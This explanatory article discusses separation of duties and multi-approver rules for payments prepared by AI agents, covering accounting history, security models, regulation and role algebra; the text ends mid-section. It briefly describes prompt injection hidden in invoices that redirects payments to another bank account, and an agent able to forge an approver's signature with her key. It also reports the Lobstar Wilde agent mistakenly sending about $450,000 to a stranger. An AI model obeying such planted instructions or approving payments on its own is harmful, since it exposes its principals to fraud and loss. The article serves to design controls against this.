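# Separation of duties and multi-signer approval for high-risk transactions driven by AI

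## What is a separation-of-duties rule, and how does it differ from asking for more signatures?

Separation of duties is a rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. Accountants have long applied it to money, so that the clerk who writes a cheque is not the one who signs it, and security specialists apply it to computer systems. The rule has a new use with AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that act through software tools and can prepare or even start a payment. A firm can require several people to approve such a payment before it is executed. Asking for more signatures sets how many people must approve, while separation of duties restricts who may approve, based on what else they have done to the same payment.

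Suppose a firm's AI agent prepares a $250,000 payment to a supplier the firm has never paid. The firm has three treasurers, Ana, Ben and Chen, who manage its cash and bank accounts, and two controllers, Dee and Eli, who keep its books and check spending against what the firm ordered.

### The path of the payment

The agent reads an invoice, creates a record for the new supplier, copies in the bank details and submits a proposed payment order. The agent can cause a loss by copying the wrong account number, and so can an outsider who sends a forged invoice or an employee who tells the agent to pay his brother's company.

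Approval comes next. A treasurer who approves a bad proposal without reading it, or in return for a bribe, turns it into a valid order. An administrator who can add himself to the list of approvers can do the same. Payment software then executes the order by sending it to the bank. Anyone who can still edit the order at that point, including the agent, can change the account number without losing the approvals.

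Reconciliation comes last. Someone compares the bank statement with the ledger and asks about anything that does not match. A dishonest reconciler cannot send money, but he can hide a $250,000 theft by recording it as consulting fees.

*Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's manual for federal agencies, distinguishes preventive controls, which avoid an unintended result before it occurs, from detective controls, which discover it afterwards, and prioritizes prevention where appropriate. Approval is preventive, while reconciliation is mostly detective and so much less useful once the money has gone to a stranger's account. Different people should also do the two tasks. If Dee approves the payment and later reconciles the bank account, she can hide her own mistake, so Eli should do the reconciliation instead.

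An AI agent with broad access can undo the separation of duties without anyone intending it. The trade publication PYMNTS warns in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* that an AI able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments collapses the old divisions "into a single attack surface". A forged invoice would then pass through every step without a second party checking it.

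### Four rules applied to the same $250,000

In its simplest form, separation of duties requires one party to prepare a transaction and a different party to approve it. Banks call them the maker and the checker. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the rule with a paycheck, which the same person should not be able to both prepare and authorise. In the example with Ana, the agent is the maker, and her approval alone would satisfy the rule.

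If Ana instructed the agent, she has both requested and approved the payment, even though the records show two parties. A firm that wants real separation has to treat the person who instructed the agent as a maker too.

Dual control is a rule that two people must act together before an action takes effect, whatever their roles. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* calls it dual authorization, or two-person control, and requires the approval of two authorized individuals. The glossary lists the two-person rule as an example of separation of duty, so usage overlaps. But under the glossary's wording, the second user can be any authorized user other than the first, so the two need not hold different roles.

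A threshold rule, written k-of-n, accepts any k approvals from a list of n eligible approvers. Under 2-of-5, any two of the firm's five people can release the payment. Under 3-of-5, the three treasurers, Ana, Ben and Chen, can still release it without a controller seeing it. Only 4-of-5 guarantees that a controller approves, but it also requires approval from four of the five people for every such payment.

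A role is a named set of people or systems that share a job or qualification, and a role rule specifies which roles must approve. Signatures from Ana and Dee satisfy the rule "one treasurer and one controller." Signatures from Ana and Ben do not, even if Chen also signs, because the three of them don't fill both roles.

The refusal makes sense because the two treasurers, Ana and Ben, report to the same manager, read the same shared inbox and, say, earn the same bonus for paying suppliers on time. A forged urgent message or pressure from the manager would reach both of them. Dee reports to someone else and has the purchase orders, contracts and delivery records, so she may notice that nobody ordered anything from this supplier, while Ana can see that the bank account is in a country where the supplier does no business. A 2024 draft of the GAO standards similarly lets managers require approval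 from "multiple levels or units" for riskier transactions.

All this depends on what the approvers look at. If Dee's approval screen shows only a summary that the agent wrote, she adds a second signature without seeing any independent evidence.

The rule usually applies to high-risk transactions, since few firms would want two departments to review every routine invoice. A firm's policy may classify a transaction as high-risk because of its amount, a new payee or the difficulty of reversing it. A policy engine, ordinary software outside the AI model that applies fixed rules to proposed actions, can identify these transactions. *Provable Compliance* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking transactions one by one, describes an agent that may spend up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month on approved cloud services. The agent can make a $3,800 payment under that standing grant, but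 its permission to review invoices and make proposals does not by itself authorize any payment. A separate file of bank transfers needs two approvers. The system releases nothing until both approvals refer to the same transaction digest, a short fingerprint computed from the transaction's exact content, which changes if the content changes.

*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating controls on business agents, describes a case closer to the one here. Someone authorized to create payment requests asks a finance agent to pay a registered vendor $75,000, and the firm's policy requires a finance approver for payments above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the payment has no effect until a finance approver approves it. Both cases are hypothetical. The $250,000 payment is high-risk for two reasons: it is larger than either, and it goes to a payee with no saved bank details.

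### People, roles, accounts and keys

"Two approvals" is an ambiguous phrase, because a system can count at least four different things. A person is a human being such as Ana. A role is a position she holds, and she may hold more than one. An account is the identity under which she logs in to a system. A key is the secret that produces a digital signature, and an approver who consents by digital signature is called a signer. Some ordinary situations in the firm give these counts:

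| Who approves, and how | People | Roles | Accounts | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Dee, each from her own account with her own key | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana and Ben, each from their own account with their own key | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana alone, standing in for Dee on holiday, from a treasurer account and a controller account, each with its key | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ana and Dee, both through one shared finance account and its key | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
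| Ana alone, from one account, with her everyday key and her spare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The holiday case is the main concern because Ana approved the payment by herself and still satisfied a rule that counts roles, accounts or keys. To prevent this, the rule must require two different people as well as two roles. With the shared account, two suitable people did approve the payment, but the organisation cannot prove it from the records. NIST asks organisations to weigh this lack of accountability before they allow shared accounts.

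Software identifies a person only by a login or signature, and relies on someone's assurance that nobody else can produce it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) points out that in the ordinary arrangement for digital wallets, whoever holds the private key has unilateral control. If Ana, an approver, leaves her key on a machine that the AI agent can operate, the agent can produce her approval without her involvement. Accounts have the same weakness. NIST defines the subjects of access rules as users or processes acting on their behalf, and the system can't distinguish an agent working under Ana's login from Ana herself.

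### How an agent comes to prepare a wrong payment

A chatbot's wrong answer leaves someone time to correct it, but as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) observes, an agent that errs has already acted. This can happen without an attacker. Nik Pash, a software engineer, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a Twitter account and a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the wallet five per cent of the supply. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged online.

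Then a software fault made the agent's session unusable. The owner, pashpashpash, writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he had to start a new session, which discarded the conversation showing the wallet's earlier balance. The agent reread old transcripts and resumed the habit, but it no longer had the information that the wallet already held tokens. A stranger with a made-up story about a sick uncle asked for about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 of the token and checked the balance after the purchase instead of before. It found 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000, treated them all as the purchase and sent them to the stranger.

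OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the sum as $441,000 and the cause as a misread request. Pash, who had access to the session records, gives a more specific explanation, though nobody else seems to have checked those records. He rules out prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent will read. To catch the error, a checker would have needed only to compare the sum requested with the sum about to be sent.

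Prompt injection is still a danger for the firm in the example, because its agent reads documents that outsiders send. An outsider might hide an instruction to use a different bank account in the invoice, in white text on a white page, where Ana wouldn't see it.

Other forgeries contain no instruction at all. ITWeb's *Beyond the red flags*, an article that draws on a software reseller, notes that an invoice can have the right order number, familiar items and a plausible amount and still come from a hijacked e-mail account. The agent that pays it has read it correctly. Software that flags unusual invoices helps less with a new supplier, which may have too little history for comparison. The article also cites a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which 76% of US organisations had faced attempted or actual payments fraud of some kind in 2025.

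Leaving such payments unapproved exposes a firm to larger losses as their speed and volume increase. If a firm sends *n* payments a day, a share *p* of them are wrong, the wrong ones average *A* each, and nobody checks them until reconciliation *T* days later, the expected loss by then is *n* × *p* × *A* × *T*. Suppose, for illustration, that one payment in a thousand is wrong, the average wrong payment is $10,000, and reconciliation happens after five days. A clerk who sends 20 payments a day exposes the firm to an expected loss of $1,000, while an agent that sends 400 a day at the same error rate exposes it to $20,000. Such errors also cluster, which the average doesn't show, because one wrong bank number in a supplier's record misdirects every later payment to that supplier.

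Approvers do not speed up when transactions do. In PYMNTS's *Accounts Payable Fraud in the Age of AI*, a survey of 150 US treasury and finance executives made with the payments company Bottomline, only 12% strongly agreed that their approval controls keep up with payment speed and volume. Bottomline has an interest in the result, and the figure excludes anyone who agreed less strongly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends pausing consequential actions for human review, but acknowledges that these pauses reduce speed and scalability. It also suggests a cooling-off period before transactions clear, so that people have time to intervene.

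### More parties must fail

A second approver from another role adds an obstacle to both fraud and honest error. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a guideline for the state's computer systems, argues that a would-be fraudster has to collude with at least one other user, meaning that they cooperate to defeat the rule. NIST makes the same reservation, saying the principle reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Similarly, an honest mistake gets past both approvers only if Dee misses what Ana missed.

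Neither effect guarantees that the approvers are right. PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026) says that a payment can pass every internal approval and still go to the wrong recipient. Suppose the new supplier is genuine, but a thief has taken over its mailbox. Dee finds a real contract, order and delivery. Ana finds enough cash and a correctly completed payment order, with bank details that match the letter in the file. Both approve in good faith, from different roles and on different evidence, and the $250,000 goes to the thief because neither phoned the supplier on a number obtained independently of that mailbox.

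## Where do these rules come from, and what is asked of AI-initiated payments today?

The rules in today's security standards come from bookkeeping and from locks that need two keys. Computer scientists combined the two in the 1970s and 1980s, and lawmakers and standards bodies later made some of the resulting rules mandatory. Hardly any of these people had AI agents in mind. No law or standard described below requires an ordinary firm to get approval from two different roles before it pays a supplier, whether a clerk or an AI agent started the payment.

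### Ledgers, vaults and launch keys

In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction changes two accounts by matching amounts. When the firm pays its new supplier $250,000, the bookkeeper reduces both the cash account and the amount the firm owes its suppliers. If he records only one of these changes, the books stop balancing, and anyone who adds them up can see the error. Bookkeepers also wrote in ink and corrected errors with new entries instead of erasing the old ones, which left a trail for the auditor. Neither practice reveals that a supplier is imaginary. The two entries for the payment still match, so the firm needs someone other than the bookkeeper to check whether any goods arrived.

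Banks protect cash with a physical form of dual control. Two employees hold different keys to the vault, or each knows part of the combination, so neither can open it alone.

The best-known version is military. When a US Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, its two officers compare the code in the order with one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. The officers then turn their launch keys simultaneously, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre must also turn its keys, so a launch takes four keys.

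The distance between the slots matters because two keys don't prove that two people are present. One officer could take his colleague's key, but he couldn't reach both slots at once. Payment software has no such physical barrier, so if Ana knows Dee's password, she can approve a payment once as herself and again as Dee.

The US Air Force's two-person concept also requires each member to know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong or unauthorised. On submarines, the commanding officer and the executive officer must both agree that the order is valid. All these procedures establish only that an order is genuine. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum has pointed out that none of them tests whether the person who gave it is sane. A treasurer who confirms that a payment order is complete and correctly signed, but never asks why the firm is paying, leaves a similar gap.

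### Two keys in a computer

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea of a two-key lock to computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is separation of privilege. Where feasible, they wrote, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that opens with a single key. They gave bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons as examples, and credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with recognizing in 1973 that the principle applied to computers.

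They reason that once the lock is shut, the owner can keep the keys apart and make different programs, organisations or people responsible for them, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. The principle is broader than separation of duties because it covers any case in which access depends on two conditions. A login that needs both a password and a code from a phone satisfies it, even if Ana has both. The login protects her account from a stranger who guesses the password, but Ana can still act alone.

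### Clark and Wilson's purchase

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, connected the accountants' practice to computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military computer security then focused mostly on secrecy, and the US Department of Defense graded systems largely on how well they stopped people from reading information they were not cleared to see. Clark and Wilson argued that a business has more to fear from improper changes to its data than from disclosure, since fraud and error both alter records.

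They described two mechanisms, the well-formed transaction and separation of duty. A well-formed transaction is a procedure that changes data only in ways that keep the records consistent with one another, as double-entry bookkeeping does. Users can't edit the accounts directly, and the procedure typically logs each change. Separation of duty addresses whether the records match the world. A computer can't verify what is in the warehouse, so the firm splits the purchase among several people, each of whom vouches for a different part of it.

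Their example has four steps: authorising the purchase order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. Payment should go ahead only if the first three steps were properly done. Someone who can do all four can place an order with a company that doesn't exist, record a delivery that never came, enter a fake invoice and pay it. The books would still balance, and only a stock count would reveal the fraud. When different people do the steps, the warehouse clerk has no delivery to record, so the payment does not go ahead.

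An AI agent with access to all four functions is in the same position as that single employee, but it could make a fraudulent payment without any motive if its inbox contained a forged invoice and a forged delivery note.

Under another rule, which Clark and Wilson called perhaps the most basic of all, anyone who creates a well-formed transaction or certifies that its program is correct may not execute it on live data. Otherwise, a programmer could write a back door into a payment program and then use it. For the firm, this means that the engineer who maintains the agent's payment tool should have no right to send payments with it.

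The full model has nine rules, five on what people must certify and four on what the system must enforce. The system keeps a list in which every entry names a user, a transaction program and the data the user may run it on, and it blocks everything else. Someone must certify that the list separates duties. Under another rule, a program that accepts information from outside, such as a typed invoice, must turn any possible input into a valid record or reject it.

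An AI agent that reads invoices can hardly pass that test, because nobody can show how it will behave on every document a stranger might send. A firm that followed the model would also treat the agent's output as outside information and have ordinary software check it before it reached the accounts.

Separation of duties fails if the people involved collude. Clark and Wilson noted that auditors certify a system on the assumption that nobody colluded. They conceded that this might seem risky but said the method had proved very effective against fraud in practice. To strengthen it, they suggested choosing at random who performs a step, so that a planned collusion is safe only by chance.

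Suppose the firm draws one treasurer and one controller at random for each high-risk payment. With three treasurers and two controllers, there are six possible pairs. If only Ana and Dee are dishonest, they have a 1 in 6 chance of being drawn for a given payment, and otherwise at least one honest approver sees it. If the firm instead drew any two of its five people, there would be ten possible pairs and their chance would fall to 1 in 10. But Ana and Ben, who share a role, would also have a 1 in 10 chance if they were the dishonest pair, whereas the role rule prevents them from being drawn together. The draw is useless if the conspirators can withdraw a payment and resubmit it until their names come up. Four attempts would give Ana and Dee slightly better than even odds, since 1 − (5/6)⁴ is about 0.52.

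### Who has already handled the invoice

Clark and Wilson's text suggests separating duties by letting each user run only certain programs. This is too rigid for a real office, as Nash and Poland argued in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* in 1990. They imagine a purchasing department in which clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them against the goods and the agreed price, and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an idle officer helps the clerks enter them, and a supervisor may verify a complicated invoice herself. This breaks the separation of duties only if the officer verifies an invoice he entered, or the supervisor authorises payment of one she verified.

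So they propose a rule that depends on who has already handled the item. A user may carry out a step on an invoice if his job permits that type of step and he has carried out no other step on the same invoice. Specialists call such a rule dynamic because what a person may do changes as the invoice is processed, whereas a static rule fixes in advance what each job may do.

To enforce a dynamic rule, software must track individuals as well as job titles. If it checked only job titles, one officer could enter and verify the same invoice, because officers are allowed to do both. Nash and Poland attach a label to each invoice, with a space for each type of step. Each space holds the name of the person who did the step, or a marker if nobody has done it yet. Before each step, the software checks whether the user's job allows it and whether the user's name is already in another space.

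On the label for the firm's $250,000 invoice, the agent's identifier would fill the space for entry. Dee verifies the invoice, and her name goes into the next space. If she then tries to authorise the payment, perhaps while covering for a treasurer, the software finds her name on the label and refuses. It accepts Ana's authorisation. If the agent alters the bank details after Dee's check, the software can reset her space to "nobody yet", and she has to check again.

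At some times, such as lunch breaks, the only person present who may authorise payments is a supervisor who has already verified the invoice. The paper predicts that staff will borrow each other's passwords if the rules make everyone wait. It would let a second qualified person repeat the verification and replace the supervisor's name on the label with her own, so that the supervisor can authorise the payment. This works only if she repeats the check, because if she just adds her name as a favour, the supervisor has still done both steps.

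The paper then describes the Racal-Guardata RGL250, a sealed hand-held device for payment instructions between bank branches. Several thousand units were in use, and its rule was static. A clerk typed in the instruction, and two officers confirmed the details on the small screen. The device then displayed an eight-digit code computed from the instruction and a secret cryptographic key. The sender could pass on the instruction by telex, fax or telephone. The recipient computed the code again, and the result was different if the amount had been changed.

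The device recognised up to twelve authorising officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Each instruction needed approval from one officer on each team, in either order. This is a role rule, with "Green" and "Yellow" in place of "treasurer" and "controller". Every day the two managers activated one or two officers from each team, so that officers who had planned a fraud together could not count on being on duty at the same time. This comes close to Clark and Wilson's random choice.

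The clerk never logged in. Banks held the officers responsible for the accuracy of what the clerk typed, so they saw no need to identify him. The RGL250 therefore failed even the lowest grade of the Defense Department's criteria that required users to log in, and it broke one of Clark and Wilson's own rules, yet auditors widely accepted it. An AI agent that prepares payments could replace the clerk without weakening this design, because its security never depended on trusting the clerk. But a firm would still want to know which agent had prepared a bad payment, and the RGL250's records would not have included that.

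A more important gap was that the device could not detect when two identities belonged to one person. The manufacturer suggested that in small branches, one of the managers could also serve as an authorising officer under a second identity. Nash and Poland assume that some banks accepted this because everyone in a small branch would notice improper switching. When an approver works from home, no colleagues are in the room to notice it.

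### How it became a requirement

American law addressed the subject through accounting. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 requires companies with securities registered in the United States to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. It also requires them to compare recorded assets with existing ones at reasonable intervals. Ten years later, Clark and Wilson raised the same concern that a company's records might not match what is in its warehouse.

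The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added personal and public accountability. Section 404 requires a company's management to report every year on whether its internal control over financial reporting works, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on that control. Section 302 requires two officers, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, to each certify the company's periodic reports, but it does not require them to approve individual payments.

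Neither statute requires a second person to approve a payment. Separation of duties comes from the framework that most companies use for their section 404 assessment, *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* (2013), published by a group of accounting bodies known as COSO. It expects management to segregate incompatible duties, and to find alternative controls where segregation isn't practical. The company decides which duties are incompatible. If a listed company let an AI agent create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments, its auditor could well report a weakness, but could not cite a rule requiring approval from, for example, one treasurer and one controller.

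NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else unless a contract requires it. Under control AC-5, separation of duties, an organisation identifies the duties that need separating and sets access rights to match. The duties are divided among different individuals or roles, and the organisation chooses the roles. Dual authorization, the catalogue's name for dual control, is an optional enhancement to control AC-3 and applies to actions the organisation selects. It requires approval from two people, whatever their jobs, although NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

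NIST includes AC-5 in its standard sets of controls for systems whose failure would do moderate or serious harm, but dual authorization is in none of the standard sets, so an agency adopts it only if it chooses to. A private firm that claims to follow SP 800-53 may therefore have separated its duties on paper without requiring two approvals for anything.

The card industry has a narrower two-person rule, which covers the handling of unencrypted cryptographic keys by hand. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard applies, through contracts with the card companies, to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4.0.1 (2024) requires their staff to handle such keys under dual control and split knowledge. Split knowledge means that each person has a component that reveals nothing about the whole key.

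The usual method is to pick a random string *A* as long as the key *K* and compute *B* = *A* ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One employee keeps *A* and the other keeps *B*. The device recovers the key as *A* ⊕ *B*, but either string alone is consistent with every possible key. Cutting a six-digit vault combination in half is much weaker, because someone who knows three of the digits has to try only a thousand combinations instead of a million. The standard requires two people with two components, but they needn't come from different departments. It protects the keys behind card payments, so it doesn't address whether the firm should pay this supplier.

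### The EU's two-person rule for AI

The closest thing in current law to a two-person rule for AI is Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification, not payments. An example is software that matches a face in a camera feed to a database. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

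The word "separately" makes this stricter than just requiring two people, since one may not simply endorse the other's conclusion. But the article doesn't require them to have different roles, and the Act's preamble says they may belong to the same organisation and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Under the amended Act, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027.

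The article does not cover payment agents, and the Act would not normally classify them as "high-risk". In finance, the Act uses that label for systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance. A firm's own policy can treat a $250,000 supplier payment as high-risk even if this law does not regulate it.

### Singapore's guidelines and its runtime framework

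Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing about AI agents that move money, with two documents that differ in legal force. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and state what the supervisor expects. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but a bank that ignores them can expect its supervisor to hold that against it.

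Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management, and about a year longer to meet those on controls throughout an AI system's life, including human oversight. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* describes controls that increase with risk, which depends partly on the AI's autonomy. Neither newspaper mentions a required number of approvers. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance agents need, which may lead to a more specific rule.

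The other document, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), is specifically about agents. MAS published the framework on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, it sets out how an institution can authorise an agent's action, trigger human review and record the decision, all before the action takes effect. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* lists the checkpoints, starting with whether the agent is registered and which controls apply to the action it proposes. A policy engine does this work, and a person reviews some of the cases.

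According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the central bank's framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank may ignore it. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that the central bank developed the approach with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, and is "asking" banks to make these checks, a word that suggests more compulsion than there is. A bank that adopts the framework has to arrange for human review of some actions. Judging by these accounts, one reviewer in any role could provide that review.

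MAS announced the next stage on 19 November 2026. It will help to develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol that lets a bank learn whom an agent represents and what it is authorized to do. It will also set up a sandbox, or supervised trial, in which agents manage companies' cash. According to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, the company in that trial sets the agent's mandate and the bank decides on what terms it accepts each instruction. This arrangement is close to the firm's situation, and would leave the firm to decide whether one treasurer can issue the mandate or a controller must also agree.

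MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said at the same event that agents with more discretion and impact need stronger controls, as The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports. That principle supports requiring extra approval for a large payment to a stranger, but it doesn't specify the type of approval.

One argument for keeping such approvals rare is their cost. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service AI agent. Customer service is very different from treasury work, and Pan's company sells to firms that build such systems. Pan still says that a large transfer to a new counterparty may deserve a person's judgment.

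### What American banks did in autumn 2026

In the United States, the most concrete limits so far have come from banks and apply to outside agents that customers use. The banks seem to have been responding to Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Some customers gave such assistants their bank passwords. The table draws on a legal update in the National Law Review (2026) and on IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

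| Bank | Date | May an outside agent move money? | Human approval of each payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced 13 October 2026; new terms from 1 January 2027 | No; read-only data through approved services | Not applicable |
| Bank of America | Interview of 14 October 2026 | Limited while the bank works out who is liable | One person, as a stated aim |
| Charles Schwab | Announced 16 October 2026 | No; read-only connections in development | Not applicable |
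| Citigroup | Announced 16 October 2026 | No; limited read-only data | Not applicable |
| Morgan Stanley | Reported 22 October 2026 | No | Not applicable |
| Wells Fargo | Terms from 24 November 2026 | Yes, at the customer's own risk | None |

These are policies and contract terms, and each bank can change its own. Only Bank of America mentioned approval. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account. For a household, that human would presumably be the account holder, so a payment would need only one approver.

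Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and the bank disclaims any duty to monitor agents. Similarly, under JPMorgan's new terms, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does, despite the bank's ban. So if an agent still gains access, the customer will struggle to argue that he did not authorise the payment.

The banks cite security as their reason, and an agent using a customer's login is indeed as hard to recognise as one using Ana's. There is little evidence of actual losses, however. IBTimes UK notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers, and Schwab's chief executive said the number of blocked agents was not high.

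The banks also have a commercial motive for restricting agents. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) cites the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who estimated what agents could cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. The three banks hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents began moving that money to wherever it earned more, and the banks had to pay 3 per cent to keep it, the cost would be about $47 billion a year. Regulators have still privately welcomed the restrictions, and think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

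Most of this concerns consumers, but the National Law Review update suggests that banks consider similar clauses in their treasury management agreements with companies. If the firm's bank added such a clause and the agent sent the $250,000 to a wrong account through the firm's own login, the bank would treat the order as the firm's instruction. A rule requiring Ana and Dee to approve would then have to take effect before the order left the firm, because the bank would not have promised to check it afterwards.

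### Signed mandates and approval specifications

Technology companies have published specifications that let an agent prove it has permission to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. If the user is present, she signs the exact basket and price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she signs an instruction that sets limits, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The card network and the bank receive a further record showing that an agent took part.

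The protocol is an open specification with no legal force, and its basic case requires one signature, the shopper's. The signature is good evidence that somebody gave permission, and the limits bind the agent to that permission, but the signature is not evidence that anyone else reviewed the payment. If Ana signed an advance mandate for supplier invoices up to $300,000, the agent could pay the $250,000 invoice without showing it to her or Dee.

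Other specifications deal with the moment of approval. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to software tools that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, recommends in its 2025 versions that there always be a human who can refuse a tool call. Because the wording is "should", a developer can leave the human out and still comply. Amazon Web Services offers a stricter control for cloud administration. A customer names a team of approvers and sets how many must agree before a protected operation, such as opening a backup vault, can run. This is a k-of-n threshold rule, and each approval is tied to an identified person.

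The firm could try to build its role rule on either kind of tool. It could make the agent's mandate valid only if both a treasurer and a controller sign it, or it could set up one approval team for each role and require both teams to approve. In either case, the firm would have to write the rule itself. Without that rule, a merchant or bank that received a mandate with only Ana's valid signature would have no way to know that Dee's was missing.

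## How is a rule that names roles written down exactly?

To write its own rule, the firm has to decide which groups of people may release a payment. The rule "one treasurer and one controller" allows six of the ten pairs that "any two of five" allows. It excludes the four pairs whose members share a role: Ana and Ben, Ana and Chen, Ben and Chen, and Dee and Eli.

The English sentence is clear enough when each person has one job, but it doesn't specify whether someone with both jobs can approve alone or what happens when a third person also approves. Software has to handle both cases, and current products handle them differently.

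### An algebra of people and roles

*Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li and Wang, 2006) proposes a notation that states both how many people a task needs and what qualifications they must have. Earlier formal separation-of-duty policies stated only the number of people. A designer who also wanted to require a manager and two clerks would split the task into three steps and attach a job title to each.

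In the longer journal version (2008), Li and Wang argue that a policy in ordinary language easily leads to misunderstanding between the officer who decides it and the designer who builds the system. A formula also lets the officer and designer test sample groups before building anything. The policy is too strict if a group that should be able to pay fails the formula, and too loose if a group that should not be able to pay passes.

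They call each formula a term, and a set of people either satisfies a term or does not. The simplest term is the name of a role. A set satisfies it if it contains exactly one person and that person holds the role. If Ana and Ben are both treasurers, {Ana} satisfies Treasurer but {Ana, Ben} does not. Any set of exactly one person satisfies the keyword All, and such a set satisfies a list of names if the person is on the list.

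Two of the operators, ⊙ and ⊗, divide the set into two groups. A set *X* satisfies φ₁ ⊙ φ₂ if one group, *X*₁, satisfies φ₁, the other, *X*₂, satisfies φ₂, and together they cover *X* (*X* = *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂). The groups may overlap. φ₁ ⊗ φ₂ has the same conditions but also requires that nobody is in both groups (*X*₁ ∩ *X*₂ = ∅).

Suppose the firm makes Chen a controller as well as a treasurer, so that he can cover for holidays. The operators then give these results:

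| Operator | Meaning | Term | Who satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊔ | or | Treasurer ⊔ Controller | Any one of the five |
| ⊓ | and | Treasurer ⊓ Controller | Chen alone |
| ¬ | not | ¬Treasurer | Dee alone, or Eli alone |
| ⁺ | one or more | Treasurer⁺ | Any group of treasurers, from one to all three |
| ⊗ | both, met by different people | Treasurer ⊗ Controller | Eight pairs |
| ⊙ | both, and one person may meet both | Treasurer ⊙ Controller | The same eight pairs, or Chen alone |

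The "and" in "one treasurer and one controller" could mean ⊓, ⊗ or ⊙. With ⊓, which a designer might pick because it looks like "and", only a person with both jobs can satisfy the rule, so nobody could have released a payment before Chen's second appointment. With ⊙, Chen can release the $250,000 by himself.

With ⊗ the payment needs two people, but Chen's second role raises the number of permitted pairs from six to eight. The new pairs are Ana and Chen, and Ben and Chen. All three are treasurers, and the rule was meant to stop treasurers from approving a payment among themselves. The term Treasurer ⊗ (Controller ⊓ ¬Treasurer) restores the original six pairs, because Chen can then approve only as a treasurer. The firm could also forbid anyone from holding both roles.

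Longer terms can mislead in the same way. One of Li and Wang's examples is ((Manager ⊙ Accountant ⊙ Treasurer) ⊓ (Clerk ⊓ ¬{Alice, Bob})⁺). It requires a manager, an accountant and a treasurer, and everyone involved must be a clerk other than Alice or Bob. In their imaginary company of six people, four sets of people satisfy it, including Doris alone, because she holds all four roles. Someone counting the job titles would probably expect it to require at least three people.

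The algebra lets designers apply "not" and "one or more" only to conditions on a single person. Li and Wang worried that people would misread anything more complicated. If ¬(Accountant ⊙ Manager) were a legal term, for example, any group of three would satisfy it, even if all three were both accountants and managers, because no group of three can satisfy the term inside the brackets.

### Three meanings of "two accountants"

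Li and Wang show that the phrase "a task requires two accountants" can describe three different policies.
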